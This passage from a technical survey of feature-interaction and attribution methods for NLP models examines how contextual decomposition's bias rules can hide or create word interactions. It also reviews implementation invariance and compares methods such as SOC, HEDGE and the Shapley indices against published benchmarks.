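The interaction is −2 − (−0.5 − 1.5) = 0. CD splits the pair detector equally between the two words, which reproduces the Shapley values.

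Suppose we assign the whole bias to γ instead.

- "good": β = 1, and the score is 1 − 3 · 1 = −2.
- "not": β = 1, and the score is −3 · 1 = −3.
- "not good": β = 2, and the score is 1 − 3 · 2 = −5.

The interaction is again −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The phrase also gets a strange score of −5, although it is the entire input and the model's output is −2. The missing +3 is in γ, which here contains only the effect of the bias.

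Finally, we can assign the whole bias to β.

- "good": β = 1 − 1 = 0, and the score is 1 − 3 · 0 = 1.
- "not": β = 1 − 1 = 0, and the score is −3 · 0 = 0.
- "not good": β = 2 − 1 = 1, and the score is 1 − 3 · 1 = −2.

The interaction is now −2 − (1 + 0) = −3.

| Bias goes to | "not" | "good" | "not good" | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β and γ, in proportion | −1.5 | −0.5 | −2 | 0 |
| γ | −3 | −2 | −5 | 0 |
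| β | 0 | 1 | −2 | −3 |

A propagation rule can therefore hide a real interaction. Regardless of the bias rule, "not" changes the model's logit by −3 next to "good" and by 0 on its own. A CD interaction of zero is not good evidence that two words act independently.

The older rule for activations does not help. If we average over the orders of adding β and γ, with the bias first, "good" again gets half of the detector's output and the interaction is 0.

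Assigning every bias to β solves the problem only by making CD unnecessary, because in a network of linear layers and ReLUs we could then get β by running the network on the phrase.

SOC uses only the model's outputs on texts, so its interaction is −3 + 3p + 3q for both versions of the model. SCD also gives this result for both. Adding "good" raises the detector's output from 0 to 1 when "not" is present and has no effect otherwise, so the average share of "good" is p. In deeper networks, SCD might give different results for the two versions, because it averages at every activation and passes the averages on.

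### Interactions that a bias rule creates

The opposite error is possible as well. Take a made-up model for the words "funny" and "slow", where u and w are 1 if the words are present:

f = ReLU(2u − w + 1)

The ReLU receives 1 for the empty input, 3 for "funny", 0 for "slow" and 2 for both. It never receives a negative number, so it changes nothing, and the model is additive on these inputs. "Funny" always adds 2 and "slow" always subtracts 1.

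With the proportional rule, "funny" gets two thirds of the bias and scores 2 + ⅔ = 2.67. "Slow" gets one third, so its β is −1 + ⅓ = −0.67, which the ReLU turns into 0. The two words together score 2 − 1 + 1 = 2. CD's interaction score is therefore 2 − 2.67 − 0 = −0.67, although the words do not interact. The ReLU changes nothing in the actual network, but it sets β to 0 when CD separates "slow" from the rest.

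### Dividing a bias consistently

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Local Interpretation of Transformer Based on Linear Decomposition*, object to the proportional rule for another reason. They want a group's share of the bias to stay the same however we divide the rest of the input. Suppose three words contribute 3, −1 and 1 to a neuron. If we treat the last two as one group, their contributions cancel and the first word gets the entire bias, but if we treat them separately, it gets 3/5.

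Using signed contributions avoids this, because the first word's share is 3/(3 − 1 + 1) = 1 in both cases. Yang and colleagues prove that, within their method, dividing by signed contributions is the only choice that makes group scores additive. But the shares become enormous when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 3 and −2.9, the shares are 30 and −29. Yang and colleagues therefore switch to absolute sizes in such cases and accept some inconsistency.

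Their method keeps the ReLU's output for the bias alone as a separate term, on the grounds that this is the model's prediction before it receives any input. It divides only the part of the bias's effect that depends on the input. In the ReLU version of the two-word model, the bias alone produces ReLU(−1) = 0, so the words share the bias's full effect of −1 equally and again score −1.5 and −0.5.

Yang and colleagues want additive scores because they consider non-additive ones inconsistent, while Jin and colleagues reject additivity because they think it hides how words combine. Neither requirement follows from the network. Additive scores are useful for dividing up an output, but they can never show the pair detector as an interaction.

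### Should equivalent networks get the same scores?

Sundararajan and colleagues think a score should not depend on a network's internal arrangement. They call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for every input, and they require a scoring method to give identical scores for equivalent networks, a property called implementation invariance. Their main argument is that explaining a prediction means assigning credit for the output to the inputs, which does not involve how the network is arranged inside.

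They also argue on practical grounds that an explanation should not depend on which training run produced the network. A network often has more weights than it needs to represent a function, so two runs may arrive at different weights that compute the same function. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm* (2019) likewise argues that an explanation should depend only on the input and the function.

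The product and ReLU versions of the two-word model do not quite violate this requirement, because they are not equivalent for every number we could feed them. At n = g = ½, the product gives −0.25 and the ReLU version gives 0.5. No text contains half of the word "not", so for someone who explains text the difference may not matter. But a strict test needs two networks that always agree, and Sundararajan and colleagues supply a pair:

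A = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

B = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks subtract 1 at different points. This could change the output only when x₁ is below 1, and then both return 0. Both return 1 for inputs of 3 and 1. The table below compares their scores, using a baseline of zero where a method needs one.

| Method | x₁ in A | x₂ in A | Interaction in A | x₁ in B | x₂ in B | Interaction in B |
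|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, basic rule | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| CD, proportional rule | 2.25 | 0 | −1.25 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Build-up | 2 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and CD both violate implementation invariance. In network A, the bias of −1 enters a neuron that receives both inputs, so CD assigns three quarters of it to x₁, which then scores 3 − 0.75 = 2.25. In network B, only x₁ feeds the neuron with the bias, so x₁ gets all of it and scores 2. The interaction is −1.25 in network A and −1 in network B, although both networks give the same output for every input.

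Integrated gradients passes because gradients obey the chain rule, so multiplying the rates of change along the intermediate steps always gives the rate for the whole function. LRP replaces these rates with proportions taken over larger changes, and Sundararajan and colleagues show that the chain rule generally fails for such changes.

The requirement applies to interactions too. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) notes that Integrated Hessians satisfies it, but an earlier method by Michael Tsang and colleagues does not. The earlier method uses a network's first layer to find interactions, and two networks may compute the same function with very different first layers. The paper warns that such scores may reflect unimportant details of the model's structure instead of its decisions.

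### The reply from propagation

Some papers allow importance scores to depend on a network's structure. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, distinguish two views of a network. If it is viewed as a function, implementation invariance is desirable. Propagation methods instead view a prediction as messages passed between neurons, so their scores depend by design on how the neurons are connected. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) assumes invariance for its own purposes but allows that an attribution method could depend on the implementation.

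This reply is strongest when the question is about the network's parts. Someone searching for the attention heads that complete a sentence with "Mary" cannot use a score that ignores heads, and two networks with the same outputs may well use different heads. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), scores that are not implementation-invariant may carry information about the architecture. Researchers studying a network's parts calculate scores to get that information.

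Even so, Pahde and colleagues do not want scores to change with every detail of the implementation. They focus on batch normalization, a layer that keeps training stable by rescaling and shifting activations. After training, the layer applies a fixed multiplication and addition, so we can merge it into the neighbouring linear layer without changing the network's outputs. They call this kind of restructuring canonization.

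Merging a batch normalization layer into the layer before it can change CD's scores without changing the network's output. The earlier neuron receives 3 from the group and −1 from the context, and its bias of 2 gives β = 4.5 and γ = −0.5. If a batch normalization layer then subtracts 2, CD splits this amount nine to one between β and γ, which leaves β = 2.7 and γ = −0.7. Merging the layers first makes the total bias zero, so β = 3 and γ = −1, with the same output of 2.

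Merging is simple when batch normalization directly follows a linear layer. In DenseNets, which are image classifiers with many connections between layers, a ReLU comes between the normalization and the next linear layer. Pahde and colleagues first swap the order of the normalization and the ReLU, which requires a new activation with an adjusted threshold, and then merge. They found that canonization generally helped for the networks they tested, though the effect depended on how they measured explanation quality.

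Canonization removes some arbitrary differences between equivalent networks, but merging batch normalization layers does not make networks A and B the same, because neither has any. It also does not change the ReLU version of the two-word model. Removing all such differences would require choosing one of many equivalent networks as the standard form, and there is no obvious way to do this for networks in general.

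The ReLU version is also a difficult case for the reply that propagation reveals a network's internal computation. The network contains a neuron that is active only when "not" and "good" appear together, so propagation should detect their interaction. With the proportional rule, however, CD's scores show no interaction between them. A method's scores can therefore depend on a network's structure without explaining that structure correctly.

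We can't choose a group score by implementation invariance alone, either. Build-up, occlusion and Shapley values all satisfy it, and so does SOC if we fix the language model, yet their interactions for "not good" range from −3 to +3. But implementation invariance gives us a simple check on propagation scores. Before using a CD score to conclude whether two words interact, we can run the model with both words, with each word alone, and with neither. These four outputs show whether the interaction exists under the chosen baseline, however the network computes it.

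## How the scores have fared in tests

### Agreement with human sentiment labels

Jin and colleagues compared several ways of scoring phrases by how closely the scores correlated with human ratings of phrases in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They applied the methods to a BERT model that was about 92% accurate and an LSTM that was about 82% accurate. They did not train either model on the phrase ratings.

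| Method | Additive | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | no | 0.663 | 0.565 |
| SCD | no | 0.602 | 0.566 |
| GradSHAP | yes | 0.599 | 0.540 |
| Phrase fed to the model alone | no | 0.489 | 0.559 |
| Occlusion | no | 0.408 | 0.490 |
| ACD | no | 0.370 | 0.186 |
| CD | no | 0.307 | 0.473 |

SOC and SCD average a phrase's effect over sampled contexts. GradSHAP combines integrated gradients with Shapley values. Feeding the model only the phrase gives the phrase's build-up score plus the baseline output, a constant that does not affect the correlation. The ACD row uses the layer rules of Singh and colleagues but not their trees.

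Being non-additive was not enough to make a method's phrase scores better. GradSHAP, the only additive method in the table, beat four of the six non-additive methods on BERT and three of the six on the LSTM. It also came within 0.003 of SCD on BERT.

One likely reason is that most phrases in a film review contain no negation or other strong interaction, so adding the words' scores works well enough. The correlation covers all the phrases, so the few where additive scores go wrong have little effect on it. This may also explain why CD did much better in 2018, when Murdoch and colleagues tested it on phrases whose sentiment opposed that of the whole review.

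Build-up, which the 2018 tests left out, beat CD on both models. On the LSTM it almost matched SOC and SCD, which need a separate language model and many samples.

CD's dependence on context explains only part of its low correlations. Jin and colleagues also averaged the scores of each word and phrase over all its appearances in 2,210 test sentences, which should reduce the influence of any one sentence. For single words on BERT, CD's correlation rose from 0.233 to 0.364, while SOC's barely changed, from 0.627 to 0.628. For phrases, which recur less often, CD's correlation rose only from 0.307 to 0.376.

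### Which explanations people trusted

Jin and colleagues also asked people to rank four explanations by how much each made them trust the model. For BERT's predictions on film reviews, SOC ranked significantly higher than ACD (p < 0.05) and GradSHAP (p < 0.001). For an LSTM that identifies relations in a sentence, such as two people being siblings, SCD ranked first, significantly above both CD and feeding the model only the phrase (p < 10⁻⁶).

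Participants' trust in a method did not closely follow its correlation. GradSHAP had a much higher correlation than ACD on BERT, yet the evidence that people preferred SOC to GradSHAP was stronger than the evidence that they preferred SOC to ACD. The participants saw the scores arranged in a tree, where a non-additive method can show "good" as positive and "not good" as negative. People may have liked seeing this reversal whether or not the scores described BERT correctly. The human study of ACD had the same weakness.

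### Plausible or faithful?

Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) distinguish explanations that are faithful to a model's reasoning from those that are merely plausible to a researcher in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*. Agreement with human labels measures plausibility. Suppose a badly trained sentiment model returns +2 for "not good". A faithful score for the phrase is positive, but human readers would label the phrase negative. A method that ignored the model and looked up the phrase in a sentiment dictionary would match the human labels better.

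Jin and colleagues deliberately trained an LSTM to misclassify isolated words. It classified "good" on its own as negative, but its accuracy on reviews did not fall. Scoring words and phrases by feeding them to the model alone gave correlations of −0.38 for words and 0.09 for phrases. The correlations for SOC and SCD stayed above 0.60 for words and 0.55 for phrases.

Jin and colleagues treat this as a failure of feeding phrases to the network on their own, and it is one if we want to know how the words work in normal reviews. But this network does classify "good" as negative when that word is the only input. The build-up score therefore accurately describes what the network does, and the score's low correlation with human labels comes from the network.

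In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) also object that such labels do not reflect the rest of the sentence, which the LSTM uses. As in the 2018 tests of CD, such labels favour scores that leave out the context.

### Deleting the most important words

Researchers can test scores without human labels by deleting the highest-scoring inputs and measuring how far the prediction falls. Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020) used this test in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* for their method, HEDGE. HEDGE builds a tree of phrases by starting with the whole text and repeatedly splitting a phrase in two where the parts interact least. It measures the interaction with the Shapley interaction index, using only neighbouring phrases as context to save computation.

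The three-word model for "not very good" illustrates a split. HEDGE uses the probability of the predicted class, but here we can use logits for "negative", which are the model's usual outputs with the sign reversed.

| Split | Interaction |
|---|---|
| "not" and "very good" | 2 − 0 − (−2) + 0 = 4 |
| "not very" and "good" | 2 − 0 − (−1) + 0 = 3 |

HEDGE chooses the lower value and separates "not very" from "good", so its tree never contains "very good", whereas the ACD tree for the same phrase did. As written, the formula takes the lowest value rather than the one closest to zero, so it would split "bad, awful" early in a negative review, because the second word adds less than the first and the interaction is negative.

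HEDGE then scores each phrase by running the model on it alone, taking the predicted class's output and subtracting the highest output for any other class. This is a build-up score without the baseline subtracted. Chen and colleagues deleted the 20% of words with the highest scores and averaged the drop in the predicted class's probability. The table shows the results for some of their methods on short film reviews from the treebank and longer ones from IMDB.

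| Method | Treebank, LSTM | Treebank, BERT | IMDB, LSTM | IMDB, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEDGE | 0.458 | 0.479 | 0.783 | 0.411 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.450 | 0.462 | 0.757 | 0.355 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.441 | 0.464 | 0.630 | 0.335 |
| LIME | 0.444 | 0.134 | 0.764 | 0.060 |
| CD | 0.384 | not tested | 0.495 | not tested |

HEDGE did best in every column, although its lead over sampled Shapley values was small on the treebank. Chen and colleagues say the Shapley estimates take 200 times as much computation as HEDGE.

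However, these results concern single words, because the researchers took the scores from the bottom of the tree. They are evidence that a word's build-up score is a good guide to which words to delete, but they don't test whether HEDGE scores or selects phrases well. When Chen and colleagues deleted only a few words, leave-one-out did better than HEDGE. They suspect this is because the test measures almost the same thing as leave-one-out. Deleting words also leaves broken sentences that the model may never have seen in training.

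Chen and colleagues invented a cohesion score for phrases. They took the most important phrase out of a text, put its words back at random positions, and measured the drop in the predicted probability, averaged over 100 shuffles per text. On the LSTM, phrases from HEDGE scored 0.020 on the treebank and 0.050 on IMDB, compared with 0.015 and 0.038 for phrases from ACD. These drops are small. Moving more words also disrupts a text more, and the paper describes no limit on phrase length in this test, so HEDGE could have scored higher because its phrases were longer.

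In a human study that limited phrases to five words, nine people saw the highest-scoring words or phrases from 100 IMDB reviews and guessed the LSTM's prediction. They were right 89% of the time with HEDGE, 85% with LIME, 82% with leave-one-out and 68% with ACD. Guessing a prediction is a better task than ranking explanations by trust, because the answer depends on the model. But a phrase that sounds negative helps people guess "negative" even if the model relied on other words.

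*PE* (2024) points out that HEDGE cannot find interactions between non-adjacent words, and that a successor without this restriction is slow. In *CafGa* (2025), Boyle, Cheng and colleagues let users choose the groups instead. Their tool scores these groups and plots how the output changes as the user removes or adds them. Participants in their study found its explanations more useful than those of two automatic methods, PartitionSHAP and MExGen. Perceived usefulness is again a measure of plausibility, though the plots give users some evidence of faithfulness.

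Deleting words can test group scores directly if the method rescores every remaining set of words after each deletion, as Schnake and colleagues did with relevance walks.

### Predicting the output on masked inputs

Another test measures how well a set of scores predicts the model's output when some of the input is hidden. Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues used this test to show that a few interactions describe language models better than additive scores do. It checks the scores against the model's own outputs on thousands of different subsets instead of only a few deletions.

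Tests of how well scores predict a model's outputs favor some methods by definition. Faith-Shap is fitted to predict those outputs, so it should do well when the test uses weights similar to those in the fit. The Shapley interaction index is not fitted this way, so a larger error does not make it a worse measure of the interactions it is defined to capture.

We can apply the same test to contextual decomposition (CD) by treating β as a prediction of the model's output on the phrase alone. But build-up would always get a perfect result, because it is defined as that output (minus a constant). So the test could find errors in CD but could never show that CD is better than build-up.

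### Models with planted interactions

Researchers can also test the scores by training a model on a task whose interactions they already know. Arras and colleagues trained small LSTMs to add two of the numbers in a sequence. The scores from CD, occlusion, the gradient multiplied by the input, and one version of LRP correlated almost perfectly with those two numbers, and the rest of the sequence received almost no credit. Fewer methods did well on subtraction.

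These tasks are a useful check on single scores. But neither addition nor subtraction contains an interaction, so a method could pass both tests and still handle "not good" badly. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019), a follow-up, also warns that passing the subtraction test does not make a method suitable for every complex task.

Jumelet and Zuidema used tasks that contain interactions. In one, a small LSTM had to recognize strings whose first two symbols are identical. It reached 100% accuracy, so it must have compared those two symbols. For each of the two, the researchers ranked its interactions with all the other symbols. The score was 1 if the interaction between the first two symbols always ranked highest, while random rankings would average about 0.5.

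| Method | Zeros as the baseline | Valid strings as the baseline | Corrupted strings as the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

Changing the baseline could turn a perfect result into one worse than chance. With a baseline of zeros, no method in the table found the interaction every time, even though the task was very simple.

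The second task was to recognize strings of correctly nested brackets, such as "()[]". The best baseline replaced each bracket with the same side of the other type. To see why it works, suppose the model returns 1 for a valid string and 0 for an invalid one. Changing only one bracket of "()" makes the string invalid, but changing both gives "[][]", which is valid. The interaction of the matched pair is therefore 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. For the first and third brackets, which are not a matched pair, changing one or both makes the string invalid, so their interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

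With this baseline, the Shapley interaction index scored 1.000, compared with 0.555 when the baseline was zeros. Integrated Hessians reached 0.837 at best, and Archipelago 0.554. Occluding both brackets of a pair also scored 1.000, which is puzzling because changing a matched pair leaves the string valid. Its occlusion score should therefore be close to zero and rank below those of other pairs. The published ranking may have used the opposite sign.

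Ordinary language has no equivalent of swapping the bracket type, so Jumelet and Zuidema tried several other baselines on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, which they had trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical. They checked whether each word interacted most strongly with the word it depends on in a parse of the sentence. The Shapley interaction index scored 0.746 with zeros as the baseline and 0.668 with padding tokens. Zeros were among the best baselines here, although they had been a poor one for brackets. We don't know that RoBERTa uses the same structure as the parser, so a low score may reflect a difference between the two as much as a fault in the method.

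A method that recovers known interactions in a small model may not do so in a large one, which they call the attribution generalisation problem. Their results support this concern and also show that comparisons of interaction methods can depend heavily on the baseline.

A formula can also serve as a planted interaction. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) uses the function x₁ + x₁x₂². With a baseline of zero, x₁ has an effect of its own and x₂ has none, so the whole second term is interaction. Integrated Hessians counts only four ninths of that term as interaction, and gives one ninth to x₁ alone and four ninths to x₂ alone. The Shapley-Taylor index counts the whole term as interaction. The result is clear, but it assumes the build-up definition, in which an input's own effect is its effect when the other input is at the baseline.

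### Do the interactions follow grammar?

Saphra and Lopez used decompositional interdependence (DI) to measure CD's interactions between words. DI is zero if two words' contributions add up. They computed it from the hidden state at the later of the two words, so it describes what the network has stored by then rather than a particular prediction.

Their LSTM had one layer of 400 units and had learned to predict the next word of Wikipedia articles. The researchers then analyzed English sentences with known grammatical structure. They counted the links between pairs of words in each sentence's dependency tree, which connects each word to the word it modifies. In "Socrates asked the student trick questions", "trick" is one link from "questions" and two from "asked".

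Words close together in a sentence had higher DI, and they also tend to be close in the syntax tree. Saphra and Lopez therefore compared only pairs the same number of words apart. They also separated open classes, such as nouns and adjectives, from closed classes, such as determiners and prepositions, because words like "the" make the next word easier to predict. In both groups, DI generally fell as distance in the tree grew, and the decline was clearer for words farther apart in the sentence.

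This is some evidence that CD's interactions reflect real structure, because nothing in the method refers to grammar. The evidence is indirect, since nobody knows the correct interaction between "trick" and "asked" in this network.

Artificial data gave the researchers more control. They generated a million symbols at random and inserted 1,000 examples of a rule in which an opening symbol predicts a closing symbol several places later, as "either" predicts "or". The symbols in between came from a list of 100 phrases. In one version of the data, each phrase also appeared 1,000 times outside the rule, so the LSTM could learn it separately. In the other, the phrases appeared only inside the rule.

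The LSTM that had seen the phrases elsewhere learned the rule faster when the test used the same phrases. When the test put random symbols between the opening and closing symbols instead, it never learned to predict the closing symbol. It had apparently learned to rely on the opening symbol and the phrase together. Its DI for the opening symbol and the phrase was also substantially higher than the other LSTM's and increased throughout training. Because the network's outputs support the interpretation of DI, this experiment is the stronger of the two as a test of CD.

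Saphra and Lopez also make a claim that the outputs can't confirm. They used CD to score only the opening symbol and found that the LSTM with familiar phrases had learned the link to the closing symbol earlier than the other LSTM. Its predictions with random symbols did not show this. They conclude that networks build long-distance rules from shorter sequences they already know. This part of the argument would fail if CD had divided the credit wrongly between the opening symbol and the rest.

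Idioms are another natural test, because the words in "piece of cake", meaning an easy task, depend on one another far more than those in "slice of cake". Saphra and Lopez left idioms to future work, and Saphra later studied them with a different measure, Shapley-Taylor interactions. *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024) found that these interactions increase within idioms. They also followed grammatical distance more closely in models trained to fill in masked words than in models trained to predict the next word. Shapley-Taylor interactions do not use CD's layer rules, so the link between interactions and grammar does not depend on those rules alone.

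### Comparisons that are missing

No published study appears to compare propagated group scores, such as those from CD or relevance walks, with sparse interaction methods such as SPEX and ProxySPEX on a current language model. Researchers compared CD, SCD and SOC scores with human labels on BERT and LSTMs, but evaluated SPEX and ProxySPEX mainly by how well they predict a model's outputs on masked inputs. A correlation of 0.663 with human ratings and an R² of 0.82 on masked reviews therefore can't be ranked against each other, because they measure different things.

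Researchers have not compared all the older methods with each other either. Chen and colleagues compared the phrases found by HEDGE with those found by ACD, but not with those found by SOC or SCD. Jumelet and Zuidema left CD, SCD and SOC out of their tests with planted interactions, so the methods at the top of Jin and colleagues' table have not been run on the tests whose correct answers are best known. Jumelet and Zuidema say that extensions of CD allow only adjacent groups to interact, although Saphra and Lopez had applied CD to pairs of words with other words in between.

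In their survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022) say that the procedures for evaluating explanations are not yet mature. These gaps are one example. To close them, researchers would have to use the same test, model, groups and baseline for every method, and decide whether a phrase's score should include the effect of its context.

The Metagame framework makes part of this comparison easier because it can derive pairwise interactions from any method that scores single inputs. Baniecki and colleagues score one word with different sets of other words present, then use Shapley values to measure how much each of those words changes the score. For example, the CP-LRP rule gives "good" a score of 1 alone and −2 next to "not", so "not" changes the score of "good" by −3. "Not" scores 0 with or without "good", so "good" does not change its score.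 Baniecki and colleagues apply the framework to AttnLRP on language models, and researchers could compare the resulting interactions with those from SPEX. However, the framework covers pairs of inputs and would not directly give a score for a longer phrase.
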